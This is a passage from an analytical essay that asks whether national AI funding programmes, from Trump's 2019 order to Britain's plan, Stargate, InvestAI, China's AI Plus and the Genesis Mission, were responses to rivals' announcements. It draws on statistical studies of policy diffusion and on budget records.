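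The American AI Initiative, which Trump established by executive order on 11 February 2019, was the closest the United States had to a national AI strategy. He told agencies to prioritise AI research, give researchers access to their data and computers, and train workers. The order came with no money, because executive orders cannot appropriate it. It refers to "strategic competitors" without naming China. The next day the Pentagon published a summary of its own AI strategy, which named China and Russia as investing heavily in military AI.

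It is hard to check whether civilian spending rose as a result. The Obama White House estimated that the government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. For 2020, the Trump administration requested nearly $1 billion for AI research outside defence. The two figures cover different agencies and use different definitions, so they do not show a trend.

China's plan therefore changed American arguments more than American budgets, at least until 2019. Fear of Japan had helped DARPA get money from Congress, but fear of China first led to a centre, a commission and an executive order. The final report of Schmidt's commission, in 2021, cited China throughout. It recommended that the government double its civilian spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, but Congress never came close to providing that sum.

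## Statistical studies of whether governments copy each other

Case histories can show that an announcement probably sped up a particular programme, as Tokyo's did for Alvey. But they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because historians mostly write about governments that acted. Researchers therefore collect data on many governments over many years and check whether each becomes more likely to act, or spends more, after others have acted.

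Statistical studies often find that governments' policies and budgets move together. It has been much harder to show that one government's decision causes another's, and no study appears to have isolated the effect of a rival's announcement on AI budgets.

### How many would have acted anyway?

Some of the programmes that follow a rival's announcement would have started anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one government announces a flagship AI programme and two years later eight of its ten rivals have programmes of their own. If 40 per cent of governments without a programme start one each year regardless, we would expect four of the ten to start in the first year and 40 per cent of the remaining six, or 2.4, in the second. That makes 6.4 without any announcement, so the announcement may account for only 1.6 of the eight.

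The excess of 1.6 programmes may be due to chance. If the ten governments decide independently, we would expect eight or more programmes about one time in four. Even if the announcement did cause the excess, it may only have accelerated programmes that were already coming. At 40 per cent a year, we would expect the group to reach eight a little over a year later without the announcement.

The answer also depends heavily on the assumed annual rate of 40 per cent. If only 20 per cent of governments would have acted each year, we would expect 3.6 programmes after two years, and the excess would be 4.4. Nobody can observe this rate directly because it is counterfactual.

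Event-history models estimate how a government's probability of adopting a policy in a given year changes with its own circumstances and with the number of other governments that have already adopted it. *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (Mallinson and Jansa, 2025) explains how they work. The researcher makes one row of data for each government in each year and enters 0 until the government adopts the policy and 1 in the year it does. The government then leaves the "risk set", the group that could still adopt. The probability that a government in the risk set adopts the policy that year is called the hazard. In the invented example, a hazard that rose from 40 to about 55 per cent after the announcement would give eight programmes in two years.

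Political scientists have used these models since 1990, when Berry and Berry published a study of American state lotteries. Berry and Berry found that a state was more likely to start a lottery if its neighbours had one, and that its own finances and elections also mattered. Their data ended in 1986, when 27 states had lotteries. By 2013, 44 states had adopted one.

Mallinson and Jansa warn that findings about a policy that is still spreading can change later, because early adopters have different reasons from late ones. An early study of medical marijuana laws found that states followed others with similar politics, but the effect disappeared when Mallinson and a colleague added later years. Researchers, like historians, also tend to study policies that many governments adopted.

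### The spread of national AI strategies

The best recent data on AI strategies come from *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026). Faveri and Bhasin searched for a strategy in each of 205 states and report that 49 had published one by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025.

Faveri and Bhasin did not estimate a hazard, but their counts allow a rough calculation:

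| Period | States without a strategy at the start | New strategies | Approximate hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | 205 | 49 | 6.6% |
| 2021–2022 | 156 | 19 | 6.3% |
| 2023–2025 | 137 | 27 | 7.0% |

The hazard (the rate at which governments without a strategy adopted one) barely changed as strategies accumulated, although the number available to copy nearly doubled after 2020. It should have risen if each new strategy made other governments more likely to write one. This is weak evidence against copying, because the keenest governments presumably acted first, which would have lowered the hazard, and copying could have offset that fall. The count also depends on what qualifies as a strategy. *Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026) puts the number of countries with one at more than 80 by mid-2025.

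Faveri and Bhasin also compared the contents of 74 strategies. They found support for national AI research in 71 and for ethical use of AI in 68, but much less agreement on human rights and public participation. Promises this common are poor evidence that one government copied another, as in the case of China's 2017 plan and the White House reports.

Their study measures how similar the strategies are but doesn't explain why. They caution that governments responding independently at the same time can look as if they influenced each other. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) compares governments' public lists of the AI systems they use. It treats clusters of similar registers as consistent with diffusion but not as a test of it, since officials may be facing the same administrative problems.

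### The spending equation

Publishing a strategy is cheap, so a study of copycat funding has to look at budgets. The usual equation is:

S(i, t) = a(i) + ρR(i, t−1) + βX(i, t) + c(t) + e(i, t)

Here S(i, t) is government i's spending in year t, and a(i) is a constant for that government, which allows for some governments always spending more than others. R(i, t−1) is the average of its rivals' spending in the previous year, weighted towards the rivals that matter most to it. X(i, t) represents the government's own circumstances, such as national income or an election, and β is their effect. The term c(t) is the effect of shocks that hit every government in that year, and e(i, t) is the unexplained remainder.

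The coefficient ρ (rho) measures how closely the government's spending follows its rivals'. Researchers usually put spending in logarithms. A ρ of 0.5 then means that when rivals spend 10 per cent more, the government spends about 5 per cent more the next year, other things being equal. A ρ of zero means no relationship. A negative ρ means that the government spends less when others spend more, as when a country relies on an ally's army.

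The researcher has to decide in advance who the rivals are. For Britain in 1982 they could have been Japan, the United States, France or all three. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991) proves that a researcher who does not already know whom people compare themselves with cannot work it out from their behaviour, and so cannot tell whether they influence each other.

### The reflection problem

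Even when researchers know which governments are rivals, a correlation between one government's behaviour and the group's average is not enough to show copying. The average is made up of the members' behaviour, so anything that affects the members also affects the average. Manski called this the reflection problem.

Suppose better chips lead a group of governments to spend more on computing. In one case, each government adds £10 million because of the chips and ignores the others. In another, each adds £5 million because of the chips, plus half of the group's average increase. The average increase is then £10 million, because 5 plus half of 10 is 10. Every budget rises by the same amount in both cases, so we cannot tell from the budgets whether any government copied another.

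In general, the average increase equals the direct effect of the common cause divided by (1 − ρ). If the cause affects all members equally, a researcher can estimate this ratio from the data, but not the direct effect and ρ separately. A researcher who overlooks the chips will attribute the whole rise to copying.

If France and Germany react to each other, the correlation between their budgets combines both effects and overstates each one. Using rivals' spending from the year before helps, but governments often announce budgets well before they spend the money, so a rival may react before the spending occurs. A common cause can also affect both countries' budgets for years.

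Including c(t) removes shocks that affect every government equally, but it can also remove the response we want to measure. Every government could hear about the Fifth Generation in October 1981, so a separate term for each year would absorb the announcement's effect along with other common shocks. The equation could detect a response only if some governments had more reason to react than others and the researcher knew which ones.

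### What studies of spending and taxes have found

*Strategic interactions in public R&D across European countries* (Hammadou, Paty and Savona, 2014) is the study closest to our question. It examines public research spending per person in 14 European Union countries from 1994 to 2006. A 10 per cent rise in similar countries' spending went with a rise of roughly 6 to 7 per cent at home (ρ between 0.56 and 0.73, depending on how the study defined similar countries). Countries followed others with similar incomes, trade or industries, but not their geographical neighbours.

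These estimates are probably too high. Hammadou and colleagues compared spending in the same year and did not include a general term for yearly shocks, so countries with similar industries could have been reacting to the same changes in technology. Their statistical method allows for mutual influence, but it cannot remove a common cause that the equation leaves out.

They also found no sign that European governments followed American or Japanese spending, which seems to count against the usual account of the Fifth Generation. But the study had only one American and one Japanese figure for each year, and these changed little. In one version of the equation, the coefficient on American spending was −0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.65. Europe could therefore have followed the United States quite closely without the study detecting it.

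Studies of broader government spending disagree. *Strategic fiscal interaction among OECD countries*, which covers 20 countries from 1982 to 2000, finds that governments reacted to each other's taxes on capital but does not establish that they reacted to each other's public investment. *Interdependence of government expenditure among European countries* (2026) finds links in how 30 European economies divide their spending. It also finds that productive spending in one country raises productivity in others, which gives governments a reason to watch each other even if they are not rivals.

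Tax credits for research are easier to study because American states have similar institutions and publish their tax rules. The states also have a clear motive to compete. Wilson (2009) estimated in *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* that when a state cuts the cost of research by 1 per cent, research there eventually rises by about 2.5 per cent, with nearly all of the increase drawn from other states.

States may have a motive to copy each other without doing so. *State Research and Development Tax Credits* (Hearn, Lacy and Warshaw, 2014) used an event-history model and found that states with high unemployment or many patents were more likely to adopt the credits. Leiser (2017) studied research credits and three other business tax incentives and found that the reasons for adoption differed among them. In her dissertation, *Essays on State Business Tax Incentives and Policy Diffusion*, she nevertheless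 considered the evidence consistent with a "race to the bottom".

The clearest warning about false positives comes from a study of a different credit, for investment in general. In *Tax Competition among U.S. States*, Chirinko and Wilson (2017) studied 48 states from 1965 to 2006 and concluded that common shocks had produced the general rise in these credits. The rise resembled copying, since no state had the credit in 1968 and 24 had tried it by 2006, and a simple model gave a positive ρ. When they let states respond over several years, and let national shocks affect some states more than others, the long-run figure became about −0.62, meaning that states tended to lower their credits when others raised theirs.

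Researchers studying state taxes had to account for states influencing each other, so they looked for events that would change other states' taxes without directly changing taxes at home, such as the re-election of governors elsewhere. An AI study would need a similar event, perhaps an election that changed one country's AI budget for reasons unrelated to AI.

One would most expect governments to react to each other's military spending. *Impacts of neighboring countries on military expenditures* (Yesilyurt and Elhorst, 2017) examined 144 countries from 1993 to 2007, allowing for shocks common to all of them. When neighbours' military spending as a share of national income rose by 10 per cent, a country's own share rose by about 2.4 per cent in the same year. Neighbours' spending in the previous year had no clear additional effect. A country's own past spending was a much better predictor,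 with a coefficient of 0.633.

The estimate for neighbours is well below the one for European research budgets, perhaps partly because Yesilyurt and Elhorst controlled for common shocks and past spending. Even with these controls, a regional war could have raised several neighbours' budgets at once. Quiroz Flores noted in *Alliances as Contiguity in Spatial Models of Military Expenditures* (2011) that neighbours' budgets might rise together because the countries are enemies or because they are cooperating, and used alliance data to distinguish the two.

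### Learning, competition, imitation and pressure

Even if researchers proved that one government's programme had led to another's, they would still want to know why. Policies can spread by four routes:

| Route | Why the government acts | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Another country's programme seems to have worked | It waits for results and copies successes more than failures |
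| Competition | It fears losing companies, sales or a military lead | It reacts most to direct rivals, often before there are results |
| Imitation | Having a programme has become normal or prestigious | It follows admired governments and copies names and wording more than budgets |
| Pressure | A stronger government or an institution demands it | It acts after a condition or deadline |

Timing helps separate competition from learning. The Fifth Generation had produced almost nothing by 1983, so no government could have learned from its results by then. A programme can also involve both, as ESPRIT did by using Japan's older method of joint research to compete with Japanese companies.

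A study could try to separate competition from imitation by comparing how a government reacts to rivals and to allies. If fear of China drives the government's AI spending, that spending should rise more after Chinese programmes than after similar ones in friendly countries. If it rises equally after both, imitation or a common cause is more likely. The comparison is imperfect because allies also compete for AI companies and researchers.

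### The missing AI budgets

Researchers cannot yet run these tests on AI funding because they lack a consistent yearly series of each government's spending. The OECD's *Tax incentives for research and development* has comparable indicators for 55 jurisdictions from 2000 to 2025. For AI, researchers mostly have headline figures, which cover different numbers of years and may include private money or relabelled existing funding.

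Researchers would also need to know what each government had planned to spend before the rival's announcement. Some finance ministries publish budget plans several years ahead. Comparing the last plan before an announcement with the next one after it would give a better estimate of the announcement's effect than comparing spending alone, especially if the sample included governments that did nothing. Researchers would still have to separate that effect from the effect of other news in the same months, such as a technical advance. They would need several announcements for this, because a single one could have come when every government was already raising its budget.

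## Government AI programmes of 2025 and 2026

In the first weeks of 2025, AI plans appeared so quickly that almost any of them could be mistaken for a response to the one before. The British government published its plan on 13 January. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones at a fraction of their price. The next day President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres in the United States. Within days the Bank of China promised AI companies 1 trillion yuan, and on 11 February the European Commission announced a €200 billion AI investment plan.

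No government designs and costs a large programme in three weeks, so each of these plans was either already in preparation or still short on detail when it was announced. Their headline figures also cover very different kinds of money, and none of Stargate's came from the American government.

Nobody can yet study these programmes as closely as Roland and Shiman studied Strategic Computing. The private papers are closed, many officials are still in their jobs, and it is too early to tell whether the money will outlast the rivalry. We have to rely mostly on earlier drafts, budgets and the plans themselves.

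### Britain's plan and its later additions

The British AI Opportunities Action Plan came out a week before Stargate and R1, so they cannot have prompted it. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, told Parliament on the day of publication that he had commissioned the plan the previous July, the month his party took office. He gave the job to Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

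In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Clifford recommended that Britain expand its "sovereign" computing capacity, meaning capacity under the state's control, at least 20-fold by 2030. Ministers agreed in their response, calling the expansion critical "if the UK is to keep pace" and promising a supercomputer that would double the capacity of the national service for AI researchers.

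Most of the money came later. By January 2026 the UK government had committed £2 billion to the computing target and up to £500 million to British AI companies through a new Sovereign AI Unit. The £2 billion was probably not a response to Stargate. If Stargate had changed ministers' minds, they would probably have raised the target or brought the date forward, but a year later the target was still a twentyfold increase by 2030.

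The government added to this in June 2026, when Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, presented an AI Hardware Plan at London Tech Week. According to The News International's *UK launches $1.5 billion AI plan focused on supercomputing, chip development* (2026), the plan was worth £1.1 billion and covered chip design as well as computing capacity. The earlier £2 billion was also for computing capacity, so the two totals may overlap.

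The next package, in October 2026, looks even less like racing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists protection from threats among its aims, alongside spreading AI across the country and helping British companies grow. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) reported £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund. More than four-fifths of that £345 million was for security. A government trying to match a rival's AI industry would presumably have put more of the money into companies.

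### Stargate and the Bank of China

Stargate is a company, although it has a name, a goal and a set period like a flagship programme. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) says the company "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. GZERO Media's *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley* describes it as a privately funded joint venture backed by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm.

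Trump announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of three of these companies beside him, and some journalists mistook the money for government funding. ITPro's *Stargate project* reported that the American government had announced $500 billion in funding.

A few days later, Yicai Global reported that the Bank of China planned to give AI companies at least 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of "special comprehensive financial support" over five years. The technology site Wccftech similarly presented this as a pledge by China and compared it with Stargate.

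The mistake is smaller here, because the Chinese state controls the bank, but a bank's financial support is mostly loans and investments on which it expects a return. The bank may also have been able to keep its promise without lending any faster than it already was. In its annual filing, the Bank of China reported that its loans to "strategic emerging industries" had risen by 26 per cent in 2024, to 2.47 trillion yuan. That is an increase of about 510 billion yuan in one year, whereas the AI plan averages 200 billion a year. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the category covers much more than AI.

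The bank also included the AI plan in its account of 2024, under the heading of serving China's economic transformation. This suggests it had prepared the plan before Stargate, although annual reports often include events from the following months. Chinese regulators had already been pushing banks in this direction. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* puts outstanding loans to small technology firms at 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, up 21 per cent in a year.

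Neither the US nor the Chinese government had announced any spending of its own, but the two misleading reports gave the impression that the US had put up $500 billion and that China had responded within a week.

Stargate could still have alarmed other governments, because a minister in Paris or Beijing who fears American computing power would care little about who pays for it.

### What DeepSeek changed

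DeepSeek's R1 was a rival's product, like AlphaGo in 2016, and other governments could see at once that it worked. Wccftech reported that DeepSeek charged about 3 per cent of what OpenAI typically did, and that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had fallen 13 per cent before the market opened.

The effect of DeepSeek's R1 on public spending is hard to predict, even in principle. A minister could conclude that China had caught up and that their own country needed to spend more. But investors sold Nvidia shares because they thought good models might need fewer chips than expected, and a finance ministry could use the same argument to spend less.

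In the United States, DeepSeek's influence is clearest in the content of policy. DeepSeek had released R1 as an open model, which anyone can download and run. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that noted the "geostrategic value" of having competitive American open models. Writing in DigiChina's collection of short specialist essays, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute drew attention to this passage. The case for open models predates R1, but DeepSeek probably strengthened it.

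Chorzempa also found that the American plan relied mainly on deregulation to speed up AI. If DeepSeek frightened the White House, the resulting policies needed little public money. Similarly, the American reaction to China's 2017 plan changed arguments more than budgets.

DeepSeek may have had as much influence at home as abroad. The section on open-source AI in the State Council's August 2025 AI policy encourages universities to count students' contributions to open-source projects towards their degrees. In March 2026, the Chinese government's annual work report said that Chinese models led the development of open-source AI worldwide. Chinese officials seem to have adopted open-source AI as policy after seeing a company succeed with it, which is learning rather than competition.

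### The Paris pledges

The French government hosted an international summit on AI in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France, nearly all of it from companies and foreign investors. On the second day Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, launched InvestAI, an initiative to "mobilise" €200 billion, according to the Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025).

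Companies and investors were to supply €150 billion of the total that the European Commission planned to mobilise. The Commission's more specific promise was a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI models, also in partnership with private investors. This fund did not yet exist. The Commission later wrote that it would develop the fund with the European Investment Bank.

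Before proposing the gigafactories, the European Union was already setting up AI factories, which give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers and advice on using them. According to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025), the Commission wanted four gigafactories with about 100,000 chips each, around four times as many as an AI factory has.

This fourfold increase is the best evidence in Europe for acceleration. The Commission already had a plan for public computing centres, and three weeks after Stargate was announced it proposed much larger ones. But the timing is weak evidence that Stargate prompted the proposal, because France had set the summit's date well in advance and leaders often save announcements for such events. Models also needed more computing power every year, which would have been a reason to build larger centres even without Stargate.

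If Stargate did influence the Commission, the Commission still did not try to match its spending. The first $100 billion that Stargate's backers promised was nearly five times the gigafactory fund. Only the €200 billion headline figure is roughly comparable to the American total, and that may have been part of its appeal.

R1 fits less well as a cause. It showed that a Chinese company could train a good model cheaply, which is not an obvious reason to build four of the largest data centres in the world. R1 might still have persuaded Europeans that they were not too late to compete, and von der Leyen's announcement called for "open, collaborative development" of the most complex models.

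The European Commission explained the gigafactories in terms of technological sovereignty. It hoped that steady demand from them would help European firms design and eventually make AI processors. Europe depended mostly on American companies in this field. ESPRIT's planners had also worried about IBM at least as much as about Japan.

Little of the Union's share may have been new money. Governments had agreed the Union's budget up to 2027 several years earlier, so any contribution before then had to come mainly from existing programmes, as it had in 2018.

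### China's "AI Plus" policy

In August 2025 China's State Council published its opinions on "AI Plus", a policy for bringing AI into nearly every part of the economy. The opinions came a month after the American AI Action Plan, but the policy was older. *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan*, by Strider, a company that sells intelligence on China, dates the first announcement to 2024. The name and method go back to the Internet Plus policy of 2015.

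The document (State Council 2025, English translation) sets a target for more than 70 per cent of the relevant users to adopt smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It also calls for more fiscal support and "patient capital" but gives no total for either, so it gave foreign governments no overall spending figure to match.

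Most of the policy is about domestic problems. The State Council wanted AI to breed better crops, help care for old people and children, fill jobs where workers are scarce, and monitor pollution. Japan's planners had similar hopes for computers in 1981. The policy discusses foreign countries mainly in a section on cooperation, where the State Council called AI an "international public good" and offered help to poorer states.

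The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, had a different tone. Its opening chapter, in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, warns of "hegemony and power politics" and fierce international competition but does not name the United States. Beijing promised "extraordinary measures" to support AI and other advanced technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026).

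China produces a plan every five years, so a rival could have influenced the contents of this one but could not have triggered it. Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan. Much of that increase is due to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which became popular between the two plans and would have led any government writing a five-year plan in 2026 to mention AI more often.

The United States had also restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in the DigiChina collection, wrote that the 2021 plan treated chips and AI as part of ordinary modernisation, while the new one emphasised breaking bottlenecks and controlling critical technologies. The USCC (2026), a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reported that Chinese leaders had pressed AI companies to use domestic hardware. American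 policy therefore did affect China's plan, but mainly through export restrictions rather than funding announcements.

Fear of falling behind explains China's new plan less well. Meicen Sun, an information scientist quoted in MIT FutureTech's article, recalled that five years earlier Chinese science officials had mainly wanted not to be too far behind the United States. She and other researchers found the new plan more confident. AI became more prominent in Chinese planning as this fear faded, though word counts don't show how much money was budgeted.

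The budgets are hard to see because so much of the money goes through banks. Triolo reported that some large Chinese banks were aiming for about 30 per cent growth in loans to innovative companies in 2026. Loans to small and medium technology firms rose from 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024 to 3.63 trillion at the end of 2025, so there was no sudden jump after Stargate.

| Announcement | Headline figure | Public money | What came before | Likely role of a rival's move |
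|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's action plan, January 2025 | Twentyfold rise in computing capacity | £2 billion, plus up to £500 million for companies | Commission of July 2024 | None from Stargate or R1 |
| Stargate, January 2025 | $500 billion | None from the American government | – | Not a government programme |
| Bank of China, January 2025 | 1 trillion yuan | Loans and investments by a state-controlled bank | Rapid growth in similar lending | Little |
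| InvestAI, February 2025 | €200 billion | A minority, probably with little new money before 2028 | AI factories | Perhaps acceleration |
| "AI Plus", August 2025 | None | Not specified | First announcement in 2024 | Little |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | No single total for AI known | Hard to separate from bank lending | Earlier five-year plans | Export controls changed the content |

### Chips and talks

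China's computing capacity is smaller than its plans suggest. The five-year plan includes very large computing clusters, but Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina, saw the plan largely as an effort to get more from the country's existing hardware. Local governments had built data centres to meet targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them, and the plan gave Beijing more control over where new ones went.

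It also encouraged companies to move to shared cloud services, which use scarce chips more efficiently than many small data centres. Schaefer cited a Chinese state-backed think tank's estimate that cloud utilisation was about 28 per cent in China, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States. In her view, the remaining obstacle to making advanced chips was an engineering problem, and the state could do little more to speed up a solution. A foreign official who read about the clusters and assumed that China would soon have them could badly overestimate the threat, much as Kahn overestimated Japanese spending in 1982.

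The American and Chinese governments also held talks about AI in September and November 2026, which they would have had less reason to do if they were interested only in racing each other. But talks are weak evidence about budgets. That November, the head of an American government AI programme was seeking more money and had to persuade Congress to provide it.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an executive order that launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. He put the Department of Energy in charge because it runs the national laboratories and some of the world's largest supercomputers. The department was to combine its computers and the government's scientific data on one platform, train models on the data, and build AI agents that could test hypotheses and run experiments. The programme's goal was to double the productivity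 of American science and engineering within ten years.

Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), looks like a response to China. In it, he compared the mission to the Manhattan Project and wrote that America was "in a race for global technology dominance". The first item in China's AI Plus policy, issued three months earlier, was to speed up scientific discovery with large scientific models and shared datasets, which closely resembles the plan for Genesis.

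But the Department of Energy had wanted such a programme since at least 2024:

| Date | Event | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | President Biden's order on AI gives the department a mandate for AI in science | Existing budgets only |
| May 2024 | The department announces FASST, a programme of AI for science | $455 million requested for all its AI projects in fiscal 2025 |
| July 2024 | The department publishes a plan for FASST | A Senate bill would allow $2.4 billion a year for five years |
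| November 2024 | FASST is still waiting for funds | None |
| August 2025 | China publishes AI Plus | No total |
| November 2025 | Trump launches Genesis | None committed |
| December 2025 | The department announces its first Genesis investments | Over $320 million |
| July 2026 | Federal agencies commit money to 278 projects | Over $5 billion |
| October 2026 | The department makes further awards | $159 million |
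| November 2026 | Senators publish a draft budget for fiscal 2027 | Up to $467.8 million, after a White House request for $1.2 billion |

The American Institute of Physics's *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024) describes how Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory explained FASST (Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology) to the Department of Energy's advisers. He suggested eleven large models for fields from particle physics to the electricity grid, each with about 100 people to develop and test it. The department would need some 2,000 more staff, and the work could fully occupy its science office's two fastest supercomputers. David Turk, the deputy energy secretary, imagined a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry".

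Genesis has the same department, laboratories, computers and data as FASST, and the same plan to train scientific models on them. FASST was public fifteen months before China published AI Plus, so the resemblance between Genesis and the Chinese policy is not evidence of copying. The two American versions differ in some ways. The supercomputing specialist Lockwood listed AI governance among the aims of FASST, and the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) promised "safe, trustworthy" systems. Trump's order has more about security, AI agents and robotic laboratories. A new president and eighteen months of technical progress are enough to explain these changes.

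Stevens spoke of "massive competition" among Western democracies and their friends, oil states that were going to put a lot of money into AI, and "adversarial Sino-Russian players". But he also argued that private companies could not afford to do this work for science, and that the department had "all the ingredients" in its staff, machines and data and had lacked only the mandate. In 1979 Robert Kahn was just as sure that American researchers were ready to do more if they were funded.

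#### The money

Trump's order committed no funds (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*). The Department of Energy drew the first $320 million from the 2025 tax law and other money it already had, according to its *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). Congress passed that law in July 2025, before China published AI Plus and before Genesis was named.

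In July 2026 the total rose sharply, with federal agencies committing more than $5 billion (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). But on the same day the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told members of Congress that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If overall funding is falling, much of the $5 billion has probably come from other research, or agencies have given the Genesis name to work they would have funded anyway.

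Darío Gil, the department official who directs the mission, rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to it, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Even if he is right about his own office, the total could still include a good deal of relabelled money, since about fifteen agencies contributed. In October the department announced another $159 million in awards, which Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reported separately from the $96 million it gave to early-career researchers.

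Companies promised a further $2.5 billion in kind, as computing time, access to models and similar help. That figure depends on the prices the companies put on this help.

Congress decides whether the programme gets new money. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, but both chambers rejected the request, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). The Senate committee's draft instead allowed up to $467.8 million for Genesis work in three of the department's offices. Congress had not passed a final budget by late November, and the department was operating at the previous year's funding level under a law that expires on 11 December.

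The department requested $455 million for AI in fiscal 2025, 53 per cent more than it had spent two years earlier (about $300 million). Growth at the same rate would have brought the figure to about $700 million in fiscal 2027. The White House asked for much more than that. The Senate committee offered much less, barely more than the department had requested before Genesis existed. These comparisons are rough because the White House request included quantum computing and the Senate figure covers only Genesis.

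Both were far below the earlier proposal for FASST, a 2024 Senate bill that would have authorised $2.4 billion a year, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. An authorisation only permits later spending, and a programme's supporters have good reason to make it generous. But an announcement that accelerates a programme should lead to a larger sum than the earlier bill proposed, and so far the proposals have become smaller.

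#### Was it a response to China?

China's AI Plus policy did not trigger the Genesis Mission. The mission's main ideas were written down well before that policy, under President Biden, and the Trump administration kept them under a new name. Officials modelled what they wanted on ChatGPT, an American product.

It is harder to rule out that rivalry with China sped the programme up. Trump might not have issued a presidential order on AI for science, or compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, if he had not thought the country was in a race. The order gave the department a programme director, deadlines and the cooperation of other agencies, and FASST had lacked most of these. But the race could equally have been a convenient argument for something the department already wanted, and the White House papers that could show whether China was the reason will be closed for years.

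The reaction in Congress so far is easier to judge. In 1983 Anthony Battista, citing Japan, urged DARPA to spend more on Strategic Computing than it had requested. In 2026, when a Chinese five-year plan made many references to AI, both chambers rejected the White House's request for the department's AI and quantum office. Gil told Wilkinson he had "no bigger priority" than Congress and argued for more investment, on the scale he thought the American economy deserved.
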